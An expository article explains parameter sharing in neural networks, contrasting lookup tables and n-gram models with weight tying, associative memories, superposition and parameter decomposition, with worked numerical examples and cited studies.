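# Parameter sharing in neural networks, and why weight updates generalise instead of filling in a lookup table

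## Lookup tables, weights and training steps

Parameter sharing means that a neural network uses the same weights for more than one input, or for more than one position within an input. Weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes, and a large language model has billions of them. Designers create some of this sharing by using one weight in many places (weight tying). The rest arises because the network processes different inputs with the same weights, and its outputs for those inputs come to depend on them (weight reuse).

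A neural network is usually contrasted with a lookup table, such as a phone book, which keeps a separate entry for each name. If a subscriber moves house, the publisher changes one number and the others stay the same. Training a neural network makes many small corrections to weights that are shared between inputs, so a correction for one input usually changes the outputs for others. These changes can produce right answers on inputs not used in training, but they can also damage what the network already did well. Trained networks nevertheless reproduce some passages of their training text word for word, which is much closer to how a lookup table behaves.

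### One prediction and one training step

A language model takes a context, such as "The cat is walking in the", and computes a probability for every possible next word. In this example, the text continues with "bedroom". The sentence comes from *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003), which describes an early neural network for predicting words.

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed, numbered vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. In this example each word can count as one token. The model first replaces each token in the context with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. These lists then pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes a new list of numbers to the next layer.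 The last layer produces a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The numbers in the embeddings are also weights, and training adjusts them with the rest.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, compare training to a guessing game: the model predicts the next token, and after a miss it receives the right answer in the form of a change to its weights. To make that exact one needs a measure of how bad the miss was, the loss. If the model gave the actual next token probability $p$, the loss is $-\log_2 p$. Suppose "bedroom" got a probability of 1/64. The loss is then 6 bits. At a probability of 1/2 it would be 1 bit, and at certainty zero. (Programmers mostly use the natural logarithm, which only changes the unit.)

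The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone moved a little. A gradient step moves all the weights at once, by a small amount, in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss on the current example or handful of examples, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. A suitably small step makes "bedroom" slightly more probable after "The cat is walking in the". Training then repeats the process on the next piece of text, and so on through trillions of tokens.

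The corrections come from texts called the training data. Developers measure the loss on test data, which they kept out of training, to find out what the corrections have achieved. Generalisation means producing correct outputs for inputs that were not in the training data.

### What counts as a lookup table

A lookup table, in the sense that matters here, has three properties:

1. It has one independent entry for each input.
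2. Writing to an entry changes no other entry.
3. An input that nobody has entered has no entry, so the table gives no answer for it.

One old kind of language model comes close to this. An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ words, and an n-gram model predicts a word from the $n-1$ words before it, by counting:

$$P(\text{word}\mid\text{context})=\frac{\text{count}(\text{context, word})}{\text{count}(\text{context})}$$

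Jurafsky and Martin give an example using 9,332 sentences that people put to a restaurant guide for Berkeley. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times, and "want" follows it 827 times, so the model gives "want" a probability of 0.33 after "i". The entry for the context "i" is the whole row of counts for the words that follow it. If one more user types "i want", the 827 becomes 828, and the other words in that row become slightly less probable because the row's probabilities must add up to one. The rows for "want", "eat" and "lunch" don't change.

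Suppose a training text contains "ruby" and "slippers" but never "ruby slippers". The table then has no entry for the pair, and the model gives "slippers" a probability of zero after "ruby". If the context itself never occurred, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Longer contexts make this problem worse. In a 4-gram model of Shakespeare's works, the context "It cannot be" has only six continuations. One of the sentences that Jurafsky and Martin generated from this model, "It cannot be but so", appears in *King John*.

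In practice nobody runs the bare table. Engineers smooth it, which means that they move some probability to sequences that the training text lacks. The crudest method adds one to every count. It supplies an answer for unseen pairs, at a high price: in the restaurant data the probability of "to" after "want" drops from 0.66 to 0.26, because so many pairs that never occurred now claim a share. A better method, interpolation, mixes the predictions from contexts of different lengths:

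$$\hat P(w_3\mid w_1 w_2)=\lambda_1 P(w_3)+\lambda_2 P(w_3\mid w_2)+\lambda_3 P(w_3\mid w_1 w_2)$$

where the $\lambda$s are mixing shares that add up to one. Now count one more occurrence of "in the bedroom". The row for "in the" changes, as before. But so does the row for "the", which feeds the prediction for every context that ends in "the", and so does the overall frequency of "bedroom", which feeds the prediction for every context there is. Writes have stopped being local. So parameter sharing of a sort, with spillover, already exists in a smoothed table of counts.

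This kind of sharing is rigid, though, because two contexts share a row only if they end in the same words. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that a model trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should give "A dog was running in a room" almost as high a probability, since the words play similar roles. Shortening the context cannot connect "cat" with "dog". Their network was meant to make that connection.

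The embeddings of a neural network are a table with one row per token, which complicates the definition. As Bengio and colleagues note, a training step in their network can skip the embeddings of all words outside the current context. This part of the network therefore has all three properties of a lookup table if the inputs are single tokens, but none of them if the inputs are whole contexts, because the row for "cat" is used in every context that contains that word. For a language model, the sensible choice of input is the whole context.

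### The counting argument

There is a quick argument that a large language model could not simply be a lookup table of contexts. Bengio and colleagues gave a version with ten consecutive words from a vocabulary of 100,000, for which a full table of probabilities has about $10^{50}$ free parameters. Similarly, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^{10}$, or about $10^{47}$, different contexts of ten tokens, and a table covering all of them must store at least one number for each. The largest models, by Jurafsky and Martin's account, have "many trillions" of parameters, or roughly $10^{13}$. The table would therefore need about $10^{34}$ times as many numbers as the model has weights, and real models accept contexts far longer than ten tokens.

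The argument also depends on the premise that a single weight cannot hold a great many entries. A weight in the common 16-bit format can take 65,536 different values, so it cannot hold more than 16 bits, however the information is encoded. Measurements on trained networks are well below that limit.

The count of $10^{47}$ possible sequences does not rule out a lookup table that holds only the contexts that occurred in training. Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish that no one will ever write, so the table can leave them out. A training text of 15 trillion tokens contains at most 15 trillion different ten-token contexts, roughly one ending at each token. That is the same order of magnitude as the number of weights in the very largest models.

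What does work against it is a comparison of sizes. Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters and a training set of 15 trillion tokens, according to the model list in *Modelling and Classifying the Components of a Literature Review* (2025). At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the model takes up 16 gigabytes. Two bytes are also enough for a token's number in a vocabulary of up to 65,536, so the training text as a plain list of token numbers takes up about 30 terabytes. (This is slightly too kind to the table. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports, which calls for 17 bits a token and about 32 terabytes.)

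A fair comparison has to allow for text compression. A model that predicts text can also compress it, and the space needed for each token is about equal to the model's loss in bits. Jurafsky and Martin report on a trigram model trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. On new text from the same paper, its uncertainty about each word was roughly equivalent to a choice among 109 equally likely words, or 6.8 bits a word. The table below applies this rate to tokens, which is a rough approximation, and then applies a far more generous one.

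| Contents | Size | Multiple of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights at 16 bits | 16 GB | 1 |
| 15 trillion tokens at 16 bits | 30 TB | 1,875 |
| The same text at 6.8 bits a token | 13 TB | about 800 |
| The same text at 1 bit a token | 1.9 TB | about 120 |

To fit the whole text into the weights, a compressor would have to use only one bit for every 117 tokens. At the 3.94 characters per token that Meta measured on English, that is one yes-or-no choice for about every 460 characters. In a passage from the mathematician Claude Shannon's letter-guessing game, reprinted by Jurafsky and Martin, the guesser needed about forty corrections in fewer than 130 characters. The web has many repeated passages, which a compressor can store in few extra bits, but developers filter out duplicate pages before training. I see no way to close a gap this large, and an 8-billion-weight network with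 this training set cannot contain all of its training text.

A second answer to the objection is that, even with unlimited storage, a table of the contexts seen in training would be of little use on new text. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) came as close as anyone to building such a table in *Infini-gram*. By their estimate, an ordinary table of 5-gram counts for 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes, ten times as much as the text itself, so they kept the text and added an index that finds every occurrence of any sequence, however long. They indexed 360 billion tokens of training text, then took new human-written documents and looked up, at each position, the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in the training text. The median was six tokens, so a table of ten-token contexts would have had no entry for at least half of the positions.

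Copying from the nearest precedent still works surprisingly well. When Liu and colleagues predicted the next token from whatever followed that longest match, they were right 47 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for a 5-gram table. But this method relies on falling back to shorter contexts, so many different inputs share an entry.

### What the argument leaves open

All this rules out a network that stores everything, but not one that stores a good deal. Sixteen gigabytes would hold 8 billion tokens as plain, uncompressed numbers, which is the text of about sixty thousand books of half a million characters each. That is one token in 1,875 of the training data, and the arithmetic allows a network to store a fraction of that size as a table would and handle the rest in another way. Liu and colleagues found a hint of this when they had language models generate text by always choosing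 the most probable token. The larger models' output matched slightly longer stretches of the indexed text, which they took as a sign of more memorisation.

Some facts also can't be derived from one another by a rule. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are often in the hands of children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. A network that gets these facts right has to store them individually somehow, though it might do so in weights that also serve other purposes.

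A network without enough space to store its training text won't necessarily generalise; it could also fail on new text. The counting argument rules out a lookup table as the explanation of how trained networks work, but it doesn't provide another explanation.

That takes answering two separate questions. The first is which other predictions change after a gradient step on "The cat is walking in the bedroom", in what direction, and by how much. For a given network, we can answer this with calculus and measurement. The second is whether the weights at the end of training, after millions of steps, amount to a rule that covers many inputs or to a collection of separate records.

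Training steps that change the outputs for many inputs do not necessarily lead to general rules. Later steps can cancel the effects of earlier ones on other examples wherever those effects raise the loss, until the network in effect treats each training example separately. A smoothed n-gram model is still a table of counts, even though updating it for one sequence also changes its predictions for others.

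Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, and Lillicrap and Kording observe that three rules are enough for unbeatable play. A table with the right reply for every position would be just as unbeatable. A network of modest size has room for either, so counting its weights would not show which it had learned. Watching it play would not show this either if its training had covered every position. Holding back some positions during training and then testing the network on them would help distinguish the two. This test is harder to arrange for a language model, because new text always consists largely of short sequences that are already in the training data.

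## Weight tying: one weight used in many places by design

In a fully connected layer, every output number depends on every input number, and the layer uses each weight once per image. Weights are therefore shared only between images (weight reuse), and no designer decides how far a correction spreads. Weight tying adds sharing within a single input. The designer requires the weights in several places to be equal, and training keeps them equal, so part of how an update spreads is fixed before training starts.

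### One filter for a whole image

The standard example is the convolutional network. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained one to read the digits in US zip codes. Each unit in its first layer computes one number from a 5×5 square of pixels, using 25 weights and an added constant. A grid of 576 such units covers the image, and all of them use the same 26 numbers, called a filter. The layer has four grids, each with its own filter, so it has 104 adjustable numbers instead of the 59,904 it would have if the units were untied. The whole network has 98,442 connections and 2,578 independent parameters.

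Le Cun and colleagues tied weights because a feature detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful elsewhere too, partly since the strokes of a distorted digit may be slightly out of place. They credited the technique to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986). After training on 9,840 digits, the network misread 1.1 percent of those and 3.4 percent of 2,707 new ones. They did not report an untied version of this network, so we can't tell from this result how much of the success was due to tying.

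It could also be due to locality, a separate design choice that restricts each unit to a small neighbourhood. The following counts are for a 32×32-pixel greyscale image and an output grid of the same size. They leave out the added constants and treat the image as wrapping round at its edges.

| Layer | Weights |
|---|---|
| Fully connected: each output uses all 1,024 pixels | 1,048,576 |
| Locally connected: each output uses a 3×3 square, with its own weights | 9,216 |
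| Convolutional: one 3×3 filter for all outputs | 9 |

Locality divides the number of weights by about 114, and tying divides it by a further 1,024.

Tying also gives the layer a translation symmetry. If the image moves two pixels to the right, the output grid does too and is otherwise unchanged. This property, $f(Tx) = T f(x)$ for every shift $T$, is called equivariance. If a later layer adds up the whole grid, the shift doesn't change the sum. The symmetry is exact only when the image wraps round. Most networks surround the image with zeros instead, so the outputs of units near the border depend partly on their position.

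### The gradient of a tied weight

Suppose a weight $w$ has $P$ copies $w_1, \dots, w_P$, one for each place where the network uses it. A change in $w$ changes every copy by the same amount, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{dL}{dw}=\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_p}$$

The gradient of the tied weight is the sum of the gradients from all the places. For a filter with outputs $z_p=\sum_j w_j x_{p+j}$, this becomes

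$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}=\sum_p \delta_p\, x_{p+j},\qquad \delta_p=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_p}$$

For example, suppose a filter with two weights, both starting at zero, is applied along a row of eight pixels, 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0. Its output at position $p$ is $w_0x_p+w_1x_{p+1}$, and the target $t_p$ is 1 where both pixels are white (1) and 0 elsewhere. The loss is $\frac12\sum_p(z_p-t_p)^2$, where $z_p$ is the output. All outputs start at 0, so only position 3 has an error. Both weights have a gradient of −1, and a step with learning rate 1/4 raises both to 1/4.

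If the white pair moves to pixels 7 and 8, the output at position 7 is 1/2, although no training image had a pair there. Without tying, the step would have changed only the two weights that belong to position 3, and the output at position 7 would still be 0. In this respect an untied layer is like a lookup table with one entry per position. Tying applies a correction at every position, whether or not it's right there. The tied step has also raised the output for a single white pixel to 1/4, where the right answer is 0.

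The sum suggests that a tied network should learn faster, and Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, calculated how much faster in a simplified setting. A small convolutional network learns to imitate another one from random inputs with $P$ positions, and a locally connected network with the same connections but no tying learns the same task. If the positions are statistically independent, the errors of the two networks follow the same curve, but the tied network moves along it exactly $P$ times faster because its filter receives a gradient from every position in each example.

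This exact speed-up disappears when the positions are correlated, as neighbouring parts of natural images are. A shared filter's errors at different positions then tend to point in the same direction and add up. In Mori and Weber's example, the untied network learned faster at equal learning rates, and with noisy labels it also settled at a lower error. When they tuned the learning rate for each network separately, the untied network performed better after short training and the tied one after long training.

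### Time steps, token positions and embeddings

Recurrent networks apply tying across time. Such a network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a list of numbers, the state, which it updates at every step:

$$h_t=g(Wh_{t-1}+Ux_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the embedding of the current token, $h_t$ is the new state and $g$ is a simple nonlinear function. The matrices $W$ and $U$ are the same at every step, so their gradients are sums over all the steps. If each step had its own matrices and the training texts stopped at 100 tokens, the network would have no weights for the 101st token.

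The transformer, the design behind most current large language models, processes the positions of a text in parallel. Each of its layers has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Each layer normally has its own matrices, but both blocks apply the same matrices at every position. A correction to how the model handles "cat" as the second word of a text therefore also affects how it handles "cat" as the 900th. During training the model predicts the next token at every position, so a passage of 1,000 tokens can contribute 1,000 terms to the gradient of one weight. The model still needs to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", which contain the same words, so designers also give it information about word order.

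A language model can also tie its input and output tables, which each have one row per token. The input table holds the embeddings. The model uses the output table to score each token, multiplying the token's row entry by entry with the model's final list of numbers and adding up the products. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, recommended using a single table for both. This reduced several language models' uncertainty about the next word and cut translation models to less than half their size without harming performance.

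When the input and output tables are separate, a training step can leave the input embeddings of words outside the context unchanged, as in a lookup table. But the step changes every row of the output table at least a little, because probabilities must add up to one, and making "bedroom" more likely lowers the scores of all the other tokens. If the two tables are tied, a step on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" therefore also changes the input embedding of "lunch".

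The two uses can pull a row in different directions. Lopardo and colleagues (*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, 2026) found that a tied table resembles the output table of a comparable untied model more than its input table. According to the summary in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), they attribute this to the output gradient, which dominates the sum early in training. Tying also saves a smaller share of the parameters as models grow. The two tables make up 73.4 percent of the parameters in Pythia 70M, a small research model, and about 9.2 percent in the version with 2.8 billion, and tying removes half of that share. The tables are tied in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 but separate in the much larger DeepSeek-V3.

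### How many examples tying saves

A wide enough fully connected network can compute anything a convolutional one can, because its unneeded weights can be set to zero and the rest can repeat the same filters at every position. Any advantage of convolution in learning a task must therefore involve the training as well as the design. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) proved in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that such an advantage exists and can be very large.

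One of their tasks is close to the example of the eight pixels. Each image is a row of $d$ pixels with two white ones, and the network must classify whether these are adjacent or separated by one black pixel. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would not change how well a fully connected network with random initial weights trains, so the network can learn which pixels are neighbours only from examples. Li and colleagues proved that it needs at least $d/10$ examples, or 100 for a row of 1,000 pixels, to bring its expected error down to a quarter. This bound also holds for training with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. For a two-layer convolutional network that fits its training examples, fewer than nine are enough for perfect performance with 99 percent probability, however long the row.

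The gap is wider in the main theorem. The input is a list of $2d$ random numbers, and the label says whether the squares of the first half add up to more than those of the second. Plain gradient descent on a fully connected network treats all rotations of the input space alike, so a network that learns this task must learn every rotated version equally well. Rotations of a $d$-dimensional space have $d(d-1)/2$ independent angles, and each yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit of information, so the number of examples has to grow as $d^2$. The number of examples a convolutional network needs does not depend on $d$.

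Li and colleagues also tried a similar task on small colour photographs, where the label depended on which of two colour channels was stronger overall. Three-layer convolutional networks with 1,260 filter weights did better on new images than three-layer fully connected networks with about 130 million weights. These tasks suit convolution, and the convolutional networks had both tied weights and local connections, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

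*Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) separates the effects of locality and weight sharing. Its images have $k$ patches of $d$ numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern or its negative, plus noise, and the others contain only noise. The network must tell the pattern from its negative. At a fixed noise level, and ignoring constants and logarithms, about $k+d$ examples are enough for a convolutional network, while a locally connected network needs at least $kd$ and a fully connected one at least $k^2d$. For 100 patches of 100 numbers, these come to 200, 10,000 and 1,000,000 examples. The locally connected network needs more examples than the convolutional one because it has to learn the pattern separately for each patch, and only about one example in a hundred has the pattern in a given patch.

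### New images from old patches

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) studies how weight tying and locality affect the outputs of image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to training images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

For a finite set of training images $\varphi_i$, there is a formula for the best possible denoiser. Given a noisy image $\phi$, it estimates the original as a weighted average of the training images, with weights

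$$W_i\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi-a\,\varphi_i\rVert^2}{2(1-a^2)}\right)$$

where $a$ is the factor by which the noising process has shrunk the original, and $1-a^2$ is the variance of the noise. As the noise decreases, almost all the weight goes to the nearest training image, and the process ends with an exact copy of it. A network that reached the lowest possible training loss would therefore amount to a lookup table of images. Since real diffusion models produce new images, something must keep them from reaching it.

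Kamb and Ganguli then derived the best denoiser that satisfies translation symmetry, locality or both. With symmetry alone, it can only produce training images shifted to other positions. With locality alone, each pixel depends only on the patch around it, so different parts of the picture can come from different training images, but each part must stay in its original place. With both constraints, the result is a mosaic in which a patch from anywhere in any training image can appear anywhere.

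The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The unconstrained denoiser can only return one of these. With 3×3 patches, the constrained denoisers can produce every black-and-white image in which each pixel has the majority colour of the 3×3 patch around it. The number of such images grows exponentially with image size.

To test the theory, they ran the formulas and the trained networks from the same starting noise and compared the finished images pixel by pixel. The theory doesn't predict the patch size, so they chose the size that best fit the trained networks at each noise level. The table gives the median $r^2$ over 100 images for some of their comparisons, where 1 means perfect agreement. ResNet and UNet are convolutional designs.

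| Training images and network | Locality and symmetry | Locality only | Unconstrained denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 photographs, ResNet | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| MNIST digits, ResNet | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| FashionMNIST clothing, UNet | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CelebA faces, UNet | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR10 photographs, UNet with attention | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The formulas reproduce some mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process, each pixel depends on a patch less than about five pixels wide, so nothing keeps the number of legs correct across the whole picture.

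Most of the improvement over the unconstrained denoiser comes from locality. Symmetry adds 0.05 for the photographs and 0.12 for the digits. For the faces, the prediction is better without symmetry, even though the UNet's filters are tied. According to Kamb and Ganguli, this is because each output of the UNet can draw on the whole image, including the zeros around its border, so the network can infer a pixel's position. That information helps with faces because eyes and mouths are in similar places in every picture.

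The formula with both constraints is still a kind of lookup table. Its entries are patches, which it combines to make new images. A close match between outputs doesn't show that the trained network stores patches in this way. It could hardly store them as a literal list, because the six main layers of the ResNet have about 3.5 million weights, while the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10 contain some 150 million pixel values.

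### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Tying can't fully explain generalisation, because untied networks also generalise and tied ones can memorise. In *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) studied a task in which the label depends on a few consecutive inputs, and showed that locally connected networks solve it as well as convolutional ones. In the case Mori and Weber analysed, where positions are independent, the untied network needs $P$ times as many examples to match the tied one. Tying can greatly reduce the number of examples needed if a pattern means the same thing everywhere.

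Weight tying is not sufficient for generalisation, because convolutional networks can also fit labels randomly assigned to images, where there is no rule to learn. A tied filter must respond in the same way to the same patch wherever it appears, but later layers can combine the responses of many filters to identify a single training image by its details.

Behboodi and Cesa (2024) showed in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* that weight-tying schemes that don't correspond to a symmetry of the task can have a generalisation bound similar to that of schemes that do. But such a bound only limits how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data, so a network with badly chosen ties can satisfy it and still do poorly on both.

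Because a language model's weights are tied across positions, it uses the same embedding row for "cat" wherever the word appears. "Dog" has a separate row. If training on sentences about cats improves predictions about dogs, the improvement has to come through the other weights that process both words, or through similarities that training has produced between the two rows.

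## How the same weights hold many words and patterns

At the start of training, the embedding rows for "cat" and "dog" are unrelated lists of random numbers. They become similar because the two words appear in similar contexts. If the training text contains both "the cat is walking" and "the dog is walking", training adjusts each row to make "walking" more probable. Both adjustments are computed through the same later weights, so the two rows move in roughly the same direction. After many such sentences the rows are close together, and the later layers compute nearly the same predictions from either one. A sentence about a cat can therefore improve predictions about a dog in the network of Bengio and colleagues.

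In a distributed representation, each word is a pattern over many units, or neurons, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many words. If each word had its own unit instead, all words would be equally different from one another, and what the network learned about one would not help with the rest.

The classic demonstration is Geoffrey Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986). Hinton trained a small network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure and twelve people in each. Given a person and a relationship, such as "father", the network had to name the relative. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, but the next layer had to represent the person as a pattern over only six units, and Hinton did not specify what these should stand for. After training, one of the six separated the English from the Italians, another tracked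 the generation, and another the branch of the family. Hinton had held back 4 of the 104 facts from training, and the network got nearly all of those 4 right. With people represented this way, much of finding a father is moving up one generation, and weights that do this for one person also do it for others. However, four test questions are very few, and the identical structure of the two trees made the task unusually easy.

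### One matrix, many pairs

Similar patterns explain what the network can transfer from one word to another, but the network must also use the same weights to attach different information to different words. The simplest model of this is an associative memory, a single matrix that stores many key-value pairs. The key $k$ is the input list of numbers, such as the embedding of a country, and the value $v$ is the list the matrix should output, such as one that stands for the country's language.

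A matrix can hold one pair as an outer product, $v k^\top$, whose entry in row $r$ and column $c$ is $v_r k_c$. To store $N$ pairs, one adds up $N$ outer products:

$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i k_i^\top$$

*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces this construction to Teuvo Kohonen's work of 1972. Training does something similar. For a single input, the gradient of the loss with respect to a matrix is an outer product of an error signal and the matrix's input, so every gradient step adds outer products to the weights.

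To retrieve a value, one multiplies the matrix by its key:

$$W k_j = v_j\,(k_j\cdot k_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} v_i\,(k_i\cdot k_j)$$

Here $k_i\cdot k_j$ is the dot product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. If all keys have length 1, the first term equals the wanted value. The second term is crosstalk, a mixture of all the other values, each weighted by how much its key overlaps with the key in use.

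A case with two pairs is small enough to work by hand. Let the key for France be (1, 0) and the key for Germany (0.6, 0.8), with a dot product of 0.6. The value for French is (1, 0) and the value for German is (0, 1). The sum of the two outer products is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The key for France gives (1, 0.6), which is French at full strength plus crosstalk of 0.6 from German. The key for Germany gives (0.6, 1). The crosstalk is considerable, but the right language scores higher both times.

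Austria was not stored, but the weights still give an output for its key, (0.8, 0.6). This key is closer to Germany's than to France's, and the output is (0.8, 0.96), so German scores slightly higher than French. A lookup table would have had no entry for Austria. The overlap between keys slightly distorts the stored values, but it also produces an answer for a new key. Here the answer happens to be right. If the values had been capitals, the same arithmetic would have wrongly given Berlin as Austria's capital.

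Crosstalk disappears if the keys are at right angles (orthogonal), because their dot products are then zero. With (1, 0) for France and (0, 1) for Germany, each column of $W$ is simply one country's value, and the matrix is a lookup table. The same is true, less visibly, of the keys (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which are also at right angles:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

All four weights take part in both retrievals, yet France gives exactly (1, 0) and Germany exactly (0, 1). Adding another outer product with France's key could overwrite the value for France. That might change all four weights, but the output for Germany would stay exactly the same. Two inputs can therefore use all the same weights and still have independent entries. A correction for one input affects the other when their keys overlap, and a later derivation extends this from one matrix to a whole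 network.

### Thousands of pairs and their crosstalk

A matrix with $d$ columns has room for only $d$ keys at right angles to one another. Beyond that number some keys must overlap, though in many dimensions the overlap can be slight. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a dot product of typical size $1/\sqrt d$, as often negative as positive. The crosstalk adds up $N-1$ values of length 1, each multiplied by a number of this kind. Contributions with random signs largely cancel, so the squares of their lengths add up instead of the lengths themselves, and the total has a length of about

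$$\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{d}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{N}{d}}$$

With 100 pairs in 1,000 dimensions, the crosstalk has a length of 0.32, compared with 1 for the wanted value. With 1,000 pairs the crosstalk is as long as the value, and with 10,000 it is more than three times as long.

A language model can still use the memory at this point, although it would be useless for a task that needed the exact value, because the model only has to give the right candidate the highest score. A candidate's score is the dot product of its value with the output. With 10,000 pairs and random values, the right candidate scores about 1. The crosstalk has a length of 3.2, but it points in no particular direction, so only about one part in $\sqrt{1000}\approx 32$ of its length falls along any given candidate. The wrong candidates' scores therefore scatter around zero with a typical size of 0.1. Even the highest of 10,000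 such scores is only about 0.4, well below the right candidate's score.

This changes the capacity a great deal. With one unit per key, a $d\times d$ matrix can store $d$ pairs. With overlapping random keys and a choice among fixed candidates it can store about $d^2$, apart from logarithmic factors, according to a theorem in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024). *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) gives a sharper threshold for the best possible weights, which do better than the plain sum of outer products. The largest number of pairs $p$ satisfies

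$$\frac{p\log p}{d^2}=\frac12$$

For $d=1000$, this comes to roughly 46,500 pairs in a million weights. Identifying one target out of 46,500 takes about 15.5 bits, so the matrix holds about 0.7 bits per weight, a small fraction of the 16 bits used to store each weight.

The theorem for $d^2$ pairs assumes that every key has a value of its own. If many keys have the same value, the capacity can be as low as $d$. The reason is that crosstalk from all the French-speaking countries points in one direction, towards French, and piles up there instead of cancelling. But a shared value is an advantage if the keys also have something in common. The outer products for one value $v$ combine into a single one:

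$$\sum_i v\,k_i^\top = v\Big(\sum_i k_i\Big)^{\!\top}$$

In the sum on the right, the part that the keys have in common grows with every new pair, while their differences partly cancel. The matrix therefore responds mainly to the common part, and a new key that contains it also produces $v$. When keys share a part in this way, the same formula that stores a list of separate facts acts as something like a rule. Distributed representations give keys a common part, as the generation unit did in Hinton's network.

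### Superposition and polysemantic units

Slightly overlapping directions can also hold more features than there are dimensions, a feature being some property of the input that the network keeps track of. This is superposition. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic made it a central topic of interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, with *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, describe the basic model in the form

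$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b)$$

The network multiplies a list of features $x$ by $W$ to compress it into fewer units, and is trained to recover the list. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a list of added constants. With five features and two units, training often arranges the five columns of $W$ as a regular pentagon if features are rarely active in the data.

The arithmetic of the pentagon shows why this works. Suppose all columns have length 1 and one feature is active with strength 1. Before the ReLU, that feature's score is 1, its two neighbours score 0.31 each, and the other two score −0.81 each. Adding a constant of −0.31 removes the neighbours' crosstalk, and the ReLU removes the negative scores. This leaves 0.69 for the active feature and zero for the other four. Slightly longer columns would raise the 0.69 to 1.

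If two features that are not neighbours are active together, each scores only 0.19, which the constant reduces to zero. The feature between them is absent from the input, yet it scores 0.62, which the constant reduces only to 0.31. The storage scheme therefore depends on features rarely occurring together. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, networks whose features were often active together did not use it and represented only the most important features.

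The first of the two units takes the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 for the five features. It responds to all of them, so no single feature describes what it does. Researchers had long seen such polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, in real networks. Superposition is one possible explanation, because a network with more features than units has to use each unit for several features. But units can also be polysemantic when the network has enough dimensions, as in the example of France and Germany, where the rotated keys make every unit respond to both countries.

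### Taking the weights apart

Polysemantic units are poor guides to what a network has learned. The weights might still separate into parts that each matter for only some inputs, even if these parts overlap in every unit. Parameter decomposition is the search for such parts, called parameter components. In the pentagon model, the natural candidates are five matrices, each containing one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. They add up to $W$, and each is an outer product that matters only when its feature is active. Standard methods of factoring a matrix, such as singular value decomposition, could not find these five matrices because they give at most two components for a matrix with two rows.

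Braun and colleagues proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network into components that add up to its weights. Each input should need as few components as possible, and each component should be as simple as possible, which means few outer products and few layers. At each training step, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, runs the network with only the top few, and adjusts them so that the output matches the original network's.

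On the pentagon it found components whose directions almost exactly matched those of the five columns (average cosine 0.998), though they were about 11 percent too short. Training was also brittle in this small case. A harder test used a network that computes a simple function for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so neurons have to serve several functions. The method found a component for each function, although some components partly carried a second one. Switching off half of the components hardly affected the output as long as those for the active inputs stayed on. The method also worked when the neurons were spread over two layers, but less cleanly.

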